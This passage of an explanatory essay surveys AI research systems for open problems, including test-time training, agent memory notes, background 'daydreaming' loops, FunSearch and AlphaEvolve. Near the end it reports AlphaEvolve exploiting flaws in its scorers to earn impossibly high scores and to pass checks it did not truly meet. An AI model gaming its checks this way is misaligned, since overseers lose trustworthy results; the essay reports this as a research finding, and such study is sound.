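TTT-Discover had the best result in every row of the table, although AlphaEvolve had already reached 0.9610 on the second autocorrelation inequality. In another chip-programming contest, TTT-Discover did not beat the best human entry. The table's comparison gave each method the same number of attempts, but TTT-Discover used more computing because it also trained the model. OpenEvolve was also at a disadvantage because its prompts grew so long that they left too little room for many of the model's answers.

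Yuksekgonul and colleagues define a discovery as any solution that scores higher than the best one known. The overlap result meets this definition, but it lowered Haugland's bound by only about 0.013%, and repeated sampling with fixed weights had also beaten his bound. The result is new and correct, but not a major discovery in the sense of premise 1.

The researchers also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. In the chip-programming task, the full method produced a program that ran in 1,203 microseconds. With the archive of saved solutions but no training, the best program took 2,061 microseconds. With training but no archive, it took 5,274, hardly better than the 5,352 from repeated sampling. The archive made the larger difference, and training helped much only when combined with it. These figures come from one run of each version on one task, so they are only a rough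 guide.

### Successors in October 2026

Training a large model on each problem takes a lot of compute. *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this by training a small model to suggest changes of strategy, which a larger, frozen model carries out. *HarnessTTT* (2026) similarly trains one model to propose search procedures, which a frozen model with nine billion weights follows. It reached 0.380919 on the overlap problem, better than Haugland's result but not as good as TTT-Discover's.

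In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) present a more direct challenge. They removed the training from TTT-Discover and a similar system, ThetaEvolve, and had the frozen model keep written notes on coding mistakes and on ideas that had raised scores. This beat the published scores for training in all nine comparisons. On the overlap problem, for instance, gpt-oss-120b reached 0.380862. On the three tasks where they measured computing use, keeping notes used about 83% to 85% less than training. Combining notes with training did worse than notes alone on both problems where they tried it.

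Liu and colleagues took the scores for training from the original papers instead of rerunning the training, and they used only one random seed for the ThetaEvolve comparisons. In two of the nine cases, even the frozen model without notes matched or beat the published result for training. Differences this small could be due to luck. But nothing in the experiment suggests that these problems require changing the weights, which is evidence against premise 2 for searches where a program can score every attempt.

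### Problems without partial scores

All of these tasks give partial credit, which TTT-Discover needs because, according to Yuksekgonul and colleagues, its current form works only with continuous rewards. A proof checker normally just accepts or rejects a proof. If it rejects all 64 attempts from one starting point, they all earn the same reward, every factor fᵢ is zero, and the model learns nothing. AlphaProof's variants are one way around this, because the network can succeed on easier problems while still failing on the target. They work only if someone can state useful easier problems, and on Fermat's Last Theorem that took much of the effort. Frey and Ribet had to connect the theorem to elliptic curves before Wiles could begin.

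### What remains for the next problem

TTT-Discover trains a model for one problem, with no attempt to preserve its other abilities, and returns the best solution. The LoRA add-on might help with a related problem, but the published experiments didn't test this. AlphaProof also starts its specialist from the general network, and the published procedure doesn't merge what the specialist learned back into that network. *HarnessTTT* comes closer to lasting learning because the search procedures it finds also work with stronger models, but those procedures are stored outside the weights.

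These systems are therefore exceptions to premise 3 only while they work on a problem. That exception would cover much of what Wiles learned during his years on Fermat, but his final argument also used an idea from his earlier research. A system that started each problem from a fresh copy of the same model would have lost that idea unless somebody had saved it.

### Learning from one model to the next

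A developer can make lessons last by training later models on what earlier ones produced. AlphaProof's 80 million practice statements came from a system that improved this way. Experts translated about 2,500 problems into Lean, and a Gemini model helped expand these into roughly 7,000 training examples. The developers trained a translator on them and had it translate problems for which they already had a correct translation. The translator did not learn during a session, but if AlphaProof could prove that its translation was equivalent to the correct one, that translation and the reasoning behind it were used to train the next translator. The collection eventually grew to about 70,000 examples.

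Zweiger and colleagues suggest doing this on a larger scale by training a model to write material for future models to learn from. They cite a projection that developers will have used all public human-written text by 2028. With such material, a new model could absorb thousands of earlier sessions, which no human researcher can do with colleagues' memories.

This is slow, and the result depends on what the developer keeps. A filter like AlphaProof's, which keeps only successes, would have removed the failed attempt that gave Wiles his special primes. A developer could keep failures too, but a person or a program would then have to judge which ones were instructive. Even with good material, the new model might learn to recite an idea but not to use it, as in the experiments on fine-tuning.

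### The 2026 prediction and the reasons for freezing

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. Amodei had said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it looks. Published work had not confirmed Douglas's prediction by early October 2026. The new methods for single problems are not designed for lasting learning, and no developer appears to have published a leading model that keeps learning from ordinary use without losing earlier abilities.

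Researchers were still debating the basics of continual learning. In *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2026) wrote that the field lacked theoretical insight into when and why continual learning fails, and offered a theory for very wide networks. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen (2026) argued in May that the field had focused on the wrong problems. Douglas could still prove right, since the year had almost three months left and companies don't publish everything. He could also claim success if "satisfying" includes good notes and long contexts, which don't change the weights.

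Even with a reliable method, companies might not let their products update their weights. Choi's worry about safety tests would remain, and *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) warns that many techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume a single model that stays the same. If a changing model began to behave badly, its developer would have to work out which update was responsible. Bing Liu similarly says that when a design has several learning systems, it is hard to tell which one made a mistake.

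Cost is another reason, because giving each of a million users a separate copy of the Qwen model would take about 470 petabytes of storage, whereas users now share one copy. LoRA add-ons are far smaller, but the developer would have to retrain them whenever it replaced the underlying model. If all users instead shared one changing model, private information from one person's work could appear in another's answers. Ordinary conversations also seldom come with a reliable score, so the developer would often not know what the model should learn from them.

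Most of these reasons matter much less for a research project. A team working on one open problem can train its own copy of an open model, check the results independently, and then discard the copy. This already costs a few hundred dollars for problems with a continuous score.

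## Written notes, memory stores and background processing

Written notes are the simplest candidate for the substitute that, according to premise 4, does not exist. They have already worked once: a frozen model used them to beat the published result from a model trained on the minimum overlap problem (Liu, Chen and colleagues). But the frozen model received a score for every attempt, whereas a researcher may work for months without any sign of getting closer to an answer.

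### How work passes from one session to the next

Compaction carries work forward within a long run by summarizing the model's context. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes how the research institute tests models on unsolved mathematical problems. A model may write up to a million tokens in each of four attempts, compacting its context as necessary. Suppose the context holds 200,000 tokens and each summary takes up 5,000. The model would then have to compact five times before reaching the million-token limit. If each summary kept a detail from the first stretch with a probability of 0.8, that detail would survive all five about a third of the time.

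An agent can also write to a file, which a program loads into the context at the start of the next session. A file avoids this repeated loss as long as the agent only adds to it.

When the notes no longer fit in the context, a program has to choose among them. It usually converts each note into an embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with a description of the current task. If a is the list for the task and b is the list for a note, the program computes

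similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

and loads the few notes with the highest values. This works well when the useful note resembles the problem. Wiles's breakthrough of 1991 came from a paper on commutative algebra that he had read years before, and a search for notes about elliptic curves might not have ranked it highly.

### Three sessions on a simulated island

In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) recorded what agents wrote down over many sessions. They put 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents on separate copies of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and gave them no task. Every hour for 30 hours, a program cleared each agent's context and returned the objects to their starting places. Each agent kept only its files, mainly a log of events and a file of knowledge and techniques.

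One agent's first three sessions resemble a small research project. In the first, it tried to reach the Spire, the island's highest point, and failed. In the second, it questioned its recorded finding that the rock could not be placed. It tried again at a greater height, and the rock stayed in place. The agent stacked blocks on top, climbed up, jumped to the Spire and recorded the technique. In the third session, it noticed that throwing the rock produced extra blocks. It repeated the throw several times to make sure, and an hour later it spelled its name in 31 cubes.

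The files recorded these results precisely. They listed the agent's route up the Spire as ten numbered steps with coordinates. They also recorded a dead end, but omitted the height at which placing the rock had failed, which was the detail that mattered. A mathematician's notes can have the same gap. If Wiles had recorded in August 1991 only that he was switching from auxiliary primes to Flach's method, a later reader would not have known how promising the old approach had seemed or what it still lacked.

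Much of the skill the agents gained through practice on the island could be stored in text files. After the 30 hours, the researchers gave each agent an hour for each of several set tasks and compared it with new agents whose memory files were empty. The experienced agents got an average of 10.3 objects onto the Spire, compared with 3.5 for the new ones. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, which requires making extra blocks, compared with two of the 13 new agents. When the researchers erased every mention of the rock trick from one agent's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other tasks did not change.

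This is good evidence that the skill was stored only in text, since the weights never changed. But an action on the island is a typed command with exact numbers, so it is unusually easy to write down, unlike Wiles's intuition for what a solution will depend on.

### Notes across a series of tasks

Other researchers have tested memory by giving the same tasks to agents with and without it. In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a model judges whether an agent succeeded at each task, without seeing the correct answer. The agent then writes a few short lessons, from failures as well as successes, each with a title, a one-sentence description and an explanation. A program stores the lessons and retrieves those most similar to the next task.

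On WebArena, a test of tasks on realistic websites, this raised the success rate by between 4.6 and 8.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding lessons from failures to those from successes raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on the shopping tasks from 46.5% to 49.7%. The lessons helped much less on a harder test, in which agents used websites from unfamiliar domains and had to get every step right. The same model's success rate on that test rose only from 1.0% to 1.6%.

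In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave the same model three roles. In the first it attempts the task, in the second it looks for lessons in the attempt, and in the third it turns those lessons into short entries for a growing playbook. Each entry has counters that record how often it helped or did harm. An ordinary program merges new entries into the playbook, so the model never rewrites the whole text.

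They tested this method, ACE, on AppWorld, where agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated applications such as email. After studying practice tasks with known solutions, DeepSeek-V3.1 improved from 42.4% to 59.4%. Without the solutions it still reached 57.2%, because it could see whether its code had run properly. In one financial test, which involved labeling items in company reports, the model got no such feedback, and learning as it went lowered its accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%. Researchers working on open problems often lack such feedback too.

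Two successors appeared in 2026. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* lets an agent improve both the playbook and the procedure for writing it, and reports higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer attempts. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues describe WikiTrace, which links every lesson to a full record of the attempt behind it. WikiTrace tells the agent to open that record when a lesson lacks detail, contradicts another lesson or comes from a failure.

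| Memory system | Model | Test | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Websites (WebArena) | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| ReasoningBank | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Websites (WebArena) | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| ReasoningBank | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Websites (WebArena) | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| ReasoningBank | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 34.2% | 38.8% |
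| ReasoningBank | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| ACE | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Simulated applications (AppWorld) | 42.4% | 59.4% |
| WikiTrace | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Average of eight sets of tasks | 79.5% | 90.2% |

In the WikiTrace experiment, ReasoningBank averaged 81.7%, only slightly more than an agent without memory. WikiTrace's own lessons reached 87.0% without links to the original records, and including the links added about three points.

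These tests show that notes help, but all of them used many short, similar tasks. Learning how a shop's website handles refunds is real learning, but it doesn't involve building a theory. *Mem²Evolve* (2026) reports that most of the benefit came from a fairly small initial memory, and that enlarging it added less and less. This may be because such tasks have only a few tricks to learn. On a problem like Fermat's Last Theorem, one would hope that later notes are worth more because they build on earlier ones.

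### How notes make an agent worse

The agents on the island also recorded false beliefs. One wrote that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them into position. It was among the weaker tower builders, and it built significantly taller towers after the researchers erased the belief. Another never learned that it could jump onto platforms by combining two commands, and it did not get onto one in 30 hours.

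Lee and colleagues looked at 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task it had solved three times out of three without memory. A model that compared the attempts traced 52% of the failures to a stored lesson. In 70 of these cases the lesson was wrong. In a simulated household, for example, one incorrect lesson was that the task was finished once an object was next to a lit lamp. In most of the other cases linked to a lesson, the agent misapplied a valid lesson or followed it when a better one was available. The remaining 48% of failures had no clear link to memory, and some were probably due to chance. When the researchers reran the agent without memory, it failed about 10% of the tasks it had usually solved before.

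*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a loop called error reproduction. An agent follows a wrong rule, and a record of its actions goes into memory. Later, the agent looks through its records for patterns and infers the same rule from its own behaviour. Deleting the original rule does not help, because the records still reflect it. The evidence for this loop is only suggestive, since it is a statistical association between earlier and later rules.

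They also compared stored records with stored rules, using three models on three tests. Records did better in seven of the nine combinations, and the other two were almost level. Their own system keeps only the records, generates new advice for each task and discards it afterward. It scored higher than every other method in seven combinations.

Rewriting stored notes is particularly risky. Zhang, Hu and colleagues studied an agent that used an earlier memory system, Dynamic Cheatsheet. The agent scored 66.7% when its notes had grown to 18,282 tokens. At the next step the model rewrote the notes as 122 tokens, and the score fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored without notes.

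Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* that gradual rewriting can be just as harmful. They used puzzles from ARC-AGI, in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of these without memory. They then had it revise its notes after each puzzle, showing it the correct solution. After ten rounds, it solved only 53% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its notes in a single pass over all 19, it still solved every one.

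Choosing puzzles that a model has just solved can exaggerate a later drop in accuracy, because the model may have solved some of them by luck. A larger experiment partly avoids this. On 33 puzzles, with ten runs in each condition, average accuracy was 58.5% without memory and 38.5% after ten rounds of revision.

In another experiment, the researchers varied what GPT-5.4 could do with its notes:

| What the agent keeps | Accuracy |
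|---|---|
| Lessons it rewrites after each puzzle | 43.2% |
| Lessons it can add or delete but not edit | 64.0% |
| Lessons it only adds, without seeing earlier ones | 70.0% |
| The full record of each puzzle, with no lessons | 76.6% |

This may explain why Ouyang and colleagues found that lessons worked better than records. ReasoningBank only adds lessons and never revises them, so it avoids the most damaging step.

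Stronger models had the same problem. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory. With full control of its own notes, it peaked at 80% and then fell to 68% by the 400th step. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, still above its starting score.

Research depends on revising earlier conclusions, such as a lemma that turns out to be false. *EvoMemBench* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether memory systems could replace facts that later information contradicted. On simple questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 65% correctly with the original text in its context, while the best memory system answered 54% correctly. When the answer required combining several updated facts, the scores were 10% and 7%. The memory systems were better at retaining facts than at replacing them, and some clearly beat the model on its own at retention. Finding the right note is often not enough, however. In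 three systems tested in *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), 61–62% of errors came after the program had retrieved the relevant memory.

These results suggest that current models are much better at keeping records than at learning general lessons from them, which weakens the case that notes refute premise 4. A complete record of eight years' work would preserve Wiles's special primes, but a frozen model could read only a little of it at a time, and choosing what to read requires some of the understanding that the record is supposed to replace. Zhang, Lin and colleagues accept that storing everything is not a long-term solution. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) lists moving lasting knowledge from memory into the model's parameters as an open problem, which is close to the remedy that premise 2 implies.

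### A loop that thinks without a prompt

All of these agents, apart from those on the island, work only when somebody gives them a task. Branwen's background process in *LLM Daydreaming* would keep going between tasks. It has four steps:

1. Pick two stored items at random.
2. Ask a model for a connection between them that is not obvious, such as an analogy, a contradiction or a hypothesis.
3. Ask a critic, which can be the same model with different instructions, to score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
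4. If the scores are high enough, add the result to the store, where it can become half of a later pair.

Branwen relies on the idea that recognising a good connection is easier than producing one, just as laughing at a pun is easier than making one up.

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items. With 10,000 items there are

10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000

or about 50 million. If generating and judging one connection takes 1,500 tokens, trying every pair once takes 75 billion. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, that would cost about $75,000. For a million items it would cost about $750 million.

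Branwen's figure of up to 20 times a model's ordinary cost is a rough upper bound, though he also says a good solution might cost a hundred times more per task. At the assumed price, a user who normally spends $200 a month would pay up to $4,000 for background thinking, enough to try about 2.7 million pairs, or 5% of the total. He sees no easy way to narrow the search, because the most valuable connections may link the items that seem least related.

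Judging the ideas may be a bigger obstacle than cost. Suppose one pair in a million contains an important idea, so there are 50 among the 50 million. Even if the critic approved all 50 and only one in a thousand of the rest, it would approve about 50,000 worthless ideas, and an expert would have to read about a thousand to find each good one. Real critics are much less accurate. The model that judged ReasoningBank's shopping tasks was right 72.7% of the time, even though those tasks had definite outcomes. The loop would then combine the worthless ideas with others, much as a wrong rule spreads through an agent's memory. Branwen recognises this danger and asks whether results need outside review before the program saves them. In mathematics, a proof checker could reject false proofs, but it couldn't identify which true statements are interesting.

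### Whether the supply of ideas would run out

Branwen argues that such a search need not slow to a halt after finding the easy connections, citing a 2021 model by the economist Charles Jones. In that model, innovation can continue at a steady rate even though people find the easy ideas first.

The argument concerns the best of many random draws. Suppose the chance that a combination is worth more than v is e^(−v), so very good ideas are extremely rare. Among K combinations, the best will be worth roughly the v at which K × e^(−v) = 1, which gives

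v = ln K

If only pairs count, 10,000 items give a best idea worth about 17.7, and 20,000 items give one worth about 19.1. Doubling the store adds only 1.4. But if items can combine in groups of any size, n items give 2ⁿ combinations, and the best is worth about

ln 2ⁿ = 0.69 n

Each new item then raises the value of the best idea by the same amount, no matter how many ideas people have already found. If the number of items grows exponentially, so does the value of the best idea.

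Branwen's loop tries only pairs, but it can build larger combinations in stages because it stores its results. This works only if the intermediate pairs look interesting on their own. Frey's link between Fermat's equation and elliptic curves mattered because of a third item, the conjecture that such curves are modular. A critic given only the link might have rejected it. Branwen thinks combinations whose parts look dull at every earlier stage may be too rare to matter.

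The calculation also assumes that somebody can check all the combinations. A hundred items have more than 10³⁰ combinations, too many for any computer to examine. So the model is a reason to think that good ideas will continue to exist, but not that a feasible search will find them.

### What unprompted systems have produced

Kevin Lin and colleagues tested a more practical kind of background processing in *Sleep-time Compute* (2025). Their model receives a text before anyone has asked about it and uses the spare time to work out and write down facts that may be useful later. When a question arrives, the model reads these notes along with the text. On mathematics problems split into background information and a question, the notes let the model reach the same accuracy with about a fifth as much computing after the question arrived. The method helped most when the question was easy to predict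 from the text. It therefore suits expected questions, whereas Branwen wants a system that finds connections nobody has thought to ask about.

The island agents came closer to that, since a program told them to continue whenever they stopped but never told them what to do. Six of them discovered that a block travels much higher if the agent throws it in the middle of a jump. The simulator's builders had not known this was possible. One agent tested its explanation by throwing while falling, which should shorten the flight, and the flight was shorter. The agents were less reliable at explaining what they saw. One decided that the ring flew farther than other objects because of its aerodynamic shape, although the simulator has no air.

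Agents with fixed weights and text files discovered the jumping throw without being asked, and the discovery was new and correct. But it was about an invented world, and *Sleep-time Compute* used problems with known answers, so neither project produced a result that experts in a scientific field have accepted as new.

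## Evolutionary program search with a database that persists

In 2023 Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which pairs a frozen language model with an automatic scorer, found something new about an open problem in mathematics. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues call this result, to the best of their knowledge, the first scientific discovery made with a language model. Progress accumulated in a database of programs, while the model itself kept nothing from one attempt to the next.

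### How the search works

The problem was about cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of n digits, each digit 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different lists add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. For n = 2, the lists 11, 12, 21 and 22 form a cap set of the largest possible size. Mathematicians know the largest size only up to n = 6.

Before a run, the researchers write a program that builds a cap set one list at a time. It goes through the lists in order of priority and skips any that would complete a forbidden trio. They also write a scorer, which checks the finished set and counts its members. The language model only has to supply the priority function, a few lines of code that give each list a number. The first version gives every list the number 0. The search then repeats these steps:

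1. Draw two priority functions from the database, favouring those with high scores.
2. Put them in a prompt, the weaker one first, followed by the empty heading of a third.
3. Have the model write the third function.
4. Run it, and throw it away if it crashes, takes too long or produces an invalid set.
5. Otherwise, store the function with its score.

For the first step, the program groups functions that have identical scores and picks group i with probability

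pᵢ = e^(sᵢ/T) / (sum of e^(s/T) over all groups)

where sᵢ is the group's score and T sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. If three groups score 16, 18 and 20 and T is 2, the probabilities are about 9%, 24% and 67%. Within a group, shorter functions are more likely to be picked.

The database consists of several separate populations, called islands, and both functions in a prompt come from the same island. This prevents one early success from taking over the whole search. Every four hours, the program empties the half of the islands whose best functions score lowest and restarts each with a copy of the best function from a surviving island.

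### A small cap set in three rounds

The largest cap set in four dimensions has 20 members. The rounds below are invented, but the scores are what these functions would receive.

The starting function treats all lists alike, so the program takes them in counting order. It ends up with the 16 lists that use only two of the three digits. Suppose the model's first idea is to favour lists with many zeros. This produces the same 16 lists, so the score doesn't change. Another attempt uses squares:

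```
def priority(v):
    a, b, c, d = v
    return 1 if c == (a*a + b*b) % 3 else 0
```

Here % 3 means the remainder after dividing by 3. The condition holds for 27 lists, and 18 of them fit together, so the score rises to 18. This function is now likely to appear in later prompts, where the model can see that squares helped and that the function ignores the last digit, d. A later attempt brings it in:

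```
def priority(v):
    a, b, c, d = v
    return 1 if any(v) and d*d % 3 == (a*a + b*b + c*c) % 3 else 0
```

Exactly 20 lists satisfy this condition, not counting the list of all zeros, which "any(v)" excludes. All 20 fit together, so the score is 20, the maximum. A mathematician could explain why with the theory of quadratic forms, but the database would contain only the function and its score.

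In eight dimensions, the starting function gives a cap set of size 256. The largest previously known had size 496. FunSearch found one of size 512, but in only 4 of 140 runs. The results required about a million samples from Codey, a fast programming model from Google. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think Codey made little use of information about the problem, and describe it as a source of varied programs with occasionally interesting ideas.

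### AlphaEvolve and its missing parts

In May 2025 Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a more powerful successor to FunSearch. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that it can rewrite programs of hundreds of lines, whereas FunSearch worked on one function of up to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples instead of millions because it uses stronger models (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro) and gives them much more information. A prompt can include several earlier programs, their scores, and background such as research papers.

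For most mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for a solution. Each program gets a fixed time, for example 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. One slow call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of trials that each take little compute. AlphaEvolve keeps the best solution as well as the programs, so a program that is good at refining solutions can continue from what a program that was good at rough exploration found.

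Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. In a review, Davis, of New York University, counts 13 mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve succeeded, compared with four for FunSearch. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969. Reaching this result took 15 successive mutations of the starting program.

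A scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its AI chips by May 2026. Google made the system generally available in July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (2025). Other groups had built open-source versions by then. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

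To find out which parts mattered, Novikov and colleagues removed them one at a time. Without evolution, every prompt contained the original program instead of the best ones so far, and results got worse on both tasks, matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem. Leaving out the background information also made results worse on both. Results on matrix multiplication also got worse when they used only a small model or let the model change just one function. The experiment is good evidence that the stored programs helped on these two tasks, though each version had only three runs.

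### Sixty-seven problems and a faulty scorer

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. The system matched the best known result on most of the problems and improved on it in several. They also reported failures, including on problems they had tried only briefly, which makes this a fairer sample than a list of successes.

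One problem is to find how flat a certain curve can be. Researchers choose a non-negative function f, and a formula that compares f with a shifted copy of itself gives an upper bound on an unknown constant. A simple choice of f gives about 1.5708, which somebody once conjectured was the best possible. Earlier researchers had lowered the bound to 1.50992 by numerical search. AlphaEvolve's successive solutions lowered it to 1.5053, 1.5040 and 1.5032. The language model cost only a few dollars in the cheapest runs that beat the earlier record. However, the last improvements came after the researchers told AlphaEvolve about a good optimisation method from the literature.

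Hints often made a large difference. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve failed to find sets as small as the best ones known. The researchers then told it only what size was possible, and it eventually found several constructions of that size. On another problem, it beat the record only after they showed it code for a classical construction. Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert in the subject. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that expert users spent many months discovering which constraints and scores led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

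The scorer also had to be free of errors that the search could exploit. On the first problem they tried, Georgiev and colleagues let the model propose any function, and the scorer estimated an integral by sampling the function at certain points. AlphaEvolve always produced a very irregular function that exploited the errors in this estimate to earn an impossibly high score. Georgiev and colleagues later restricted similar problems to step functions, whose integrals a computer can calculate reliably. In other cases, the scorer was meant to verify that a function was positive everywhere but checked only certain points, and AlphaEvolve found functions that passed without being positive everywhere.

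A database makes a mistake in the scorer worse, because a false solution with a very high score is likely to become a parent, and later programs then copy its trick. An agent's notes can spread a false belief too, but with a database, a person can fix the scorer and rescore all the stored programs.

### Evolution against repeated sampling

A search that makes thousands of attempts might succeed even if it learns nothing from them. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested this on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems, with a budget of $20 per method per problem. They compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, with two much simpler methods. Random sampling repeatedly asks the model for a program and keeps the best one. Sequential sampling also shows the model some earlier programs, chosen at random from those that ran without errors,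 regardless of their scores.

| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
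| Ratio of largest to smallest distance (lower) | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Points that form no small triangle (higher) | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Spheres touching a central sphere, 11 dimensions (higher) | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circles packed in a square (higher) | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The comparison used only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so chance may have decided some of the close results.

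How people state the problem seems to matter more than the search method. On the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve and all three of these methods lowered the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482 with the same budget.

Comparisons of evolution with independent sampling often give each method the same number of attempts. This favours evolution, because its prompts contain earlier programs and so each attempt uses more tokens. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, analysed 600 recorded runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks. They found that equal numbers of attempts gave evolution roughly six times the token budget of independent sampling. When they equalised the tokens and removed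 solutions that exploited the scorers, evolution's lead was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method. In the other three, all on the same task, it was between 23% and 28%.

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) evolved control programs for mobile networks. Over 64 attempts per run, all three evolutionary versions kept improving, while prompting alone gained little after the first few. But this comparison also counted attempts rather than tokens, so evolution may have used more tokens.

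Even at a fixed budget, the better method can depend on whether the budget is spent on many short runs or fewer long ones. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), the same IBM team varied the number and length of separate runs. On one task, the method that looked worst with a single run was the best with forty.

These results greatly weaken the claim that discoveries of this kind depend on accumulation. On many of the problems, a model that starts fresh each time does about as well. The exceptions are probably problems that need a long series of improvements. The sphere problem in the table may be one, since none of the $20 searches came close to AlphaEvolve's 593. But AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, and its users gave it more expert knowledge.

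### What the database keeps

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve don't train the model during the search, so all the progress is in the stored programs and solutions. In this respect they are an exception to premise 2, because each step builds on earlier work without any lasting change in the model. Some other systems, such as TTT-Discover, also train the model during the search.

Most of the reasoning behind the programs is not saved. In one published example, AlphaEvolve was improving an image-recognition program. The model generated an explanation that the network was too small and needed protection against memorising its training data, followed by the code changes. In the published outline of the system, the database receives the new program and its results, but not this explanation. A few reasons survive as comments in the code, such as a note in the matrix multiplication program that smaller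 starting values encourage simpler solutions.

FunSearch keeps even less information about failures. It discards programs that don't run, rarely shows the model a program with a low score, and regularly deletes half of the islands. In the small cap set example, the function that favoured zeros would stay in the database for a while with its score of 16, but with no record of whether the idea was bad or just badly implemented, and the model might try it again many times.

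The missing reasons can be valuable. FunSearch also worked on a related quantity, the rate at which cap sets grow as n increases, and found a program that raised the best lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. When the researchers read the program, they noticed that it treated certain groups of digits symmetrically. They restricted the search to symmetric solutions, and the bound rose to 2.2202, a gain more than four times as large as the first. It was the largest improvement in 20 years, though still far from the upper bound of 2.756.

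A system could save such insights as text. AlphaEvolve does this a little. Its model also writes instructions for its own prompts, and the system evolves them in a second database. Removing this part worsened the results on matrix multiplication. In a system by Grayeli and colleagues, a model summarises what successful programs have in common, but Novikov and colleagues say the benefits at AlphaEvolve's scale need more investigation. There is better evidence from Liu, Chen and colleagues, who successfully replaced training with written notes.

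Written lessons are less dangerous here than in an agent's general memory, because the scorer still tests every program. A wrong note usually just wastes attempts. It could do more harm if it steered the search away from the only approach that works, though giving each island its own notes might limit this. Notes can also be too long. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* strongly recommends keeping the background material in a prompt under 200,000 tokens, because more than that makes the proposed changes worse.

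### Problems with no partial credit

The method depends on scores that rise before the problem is solved. Suppose a solution requires 15 changes, as in the matrix multiplication case, and each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the next one. If every change raises the score, the search can save each in turn and needs about 1,500 attempts on average. If the score stays at zero until all 15 are in place, the search has no basis for choosing which attempts to build on, and the chance of 15 correct changes in a row is 1 in 10³⁰. A model that reasons well can improve these odds by making several changes at once, but the difference remains enormous.

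Researchers often have to create the partial credit themselves. The number of multiplications is a whole number, so there is no score between 49 and 48. Novikov and colleagues therefore also scored how often a program reached its best result from different random starting points, so reaching 49 more reliably counted as progress.

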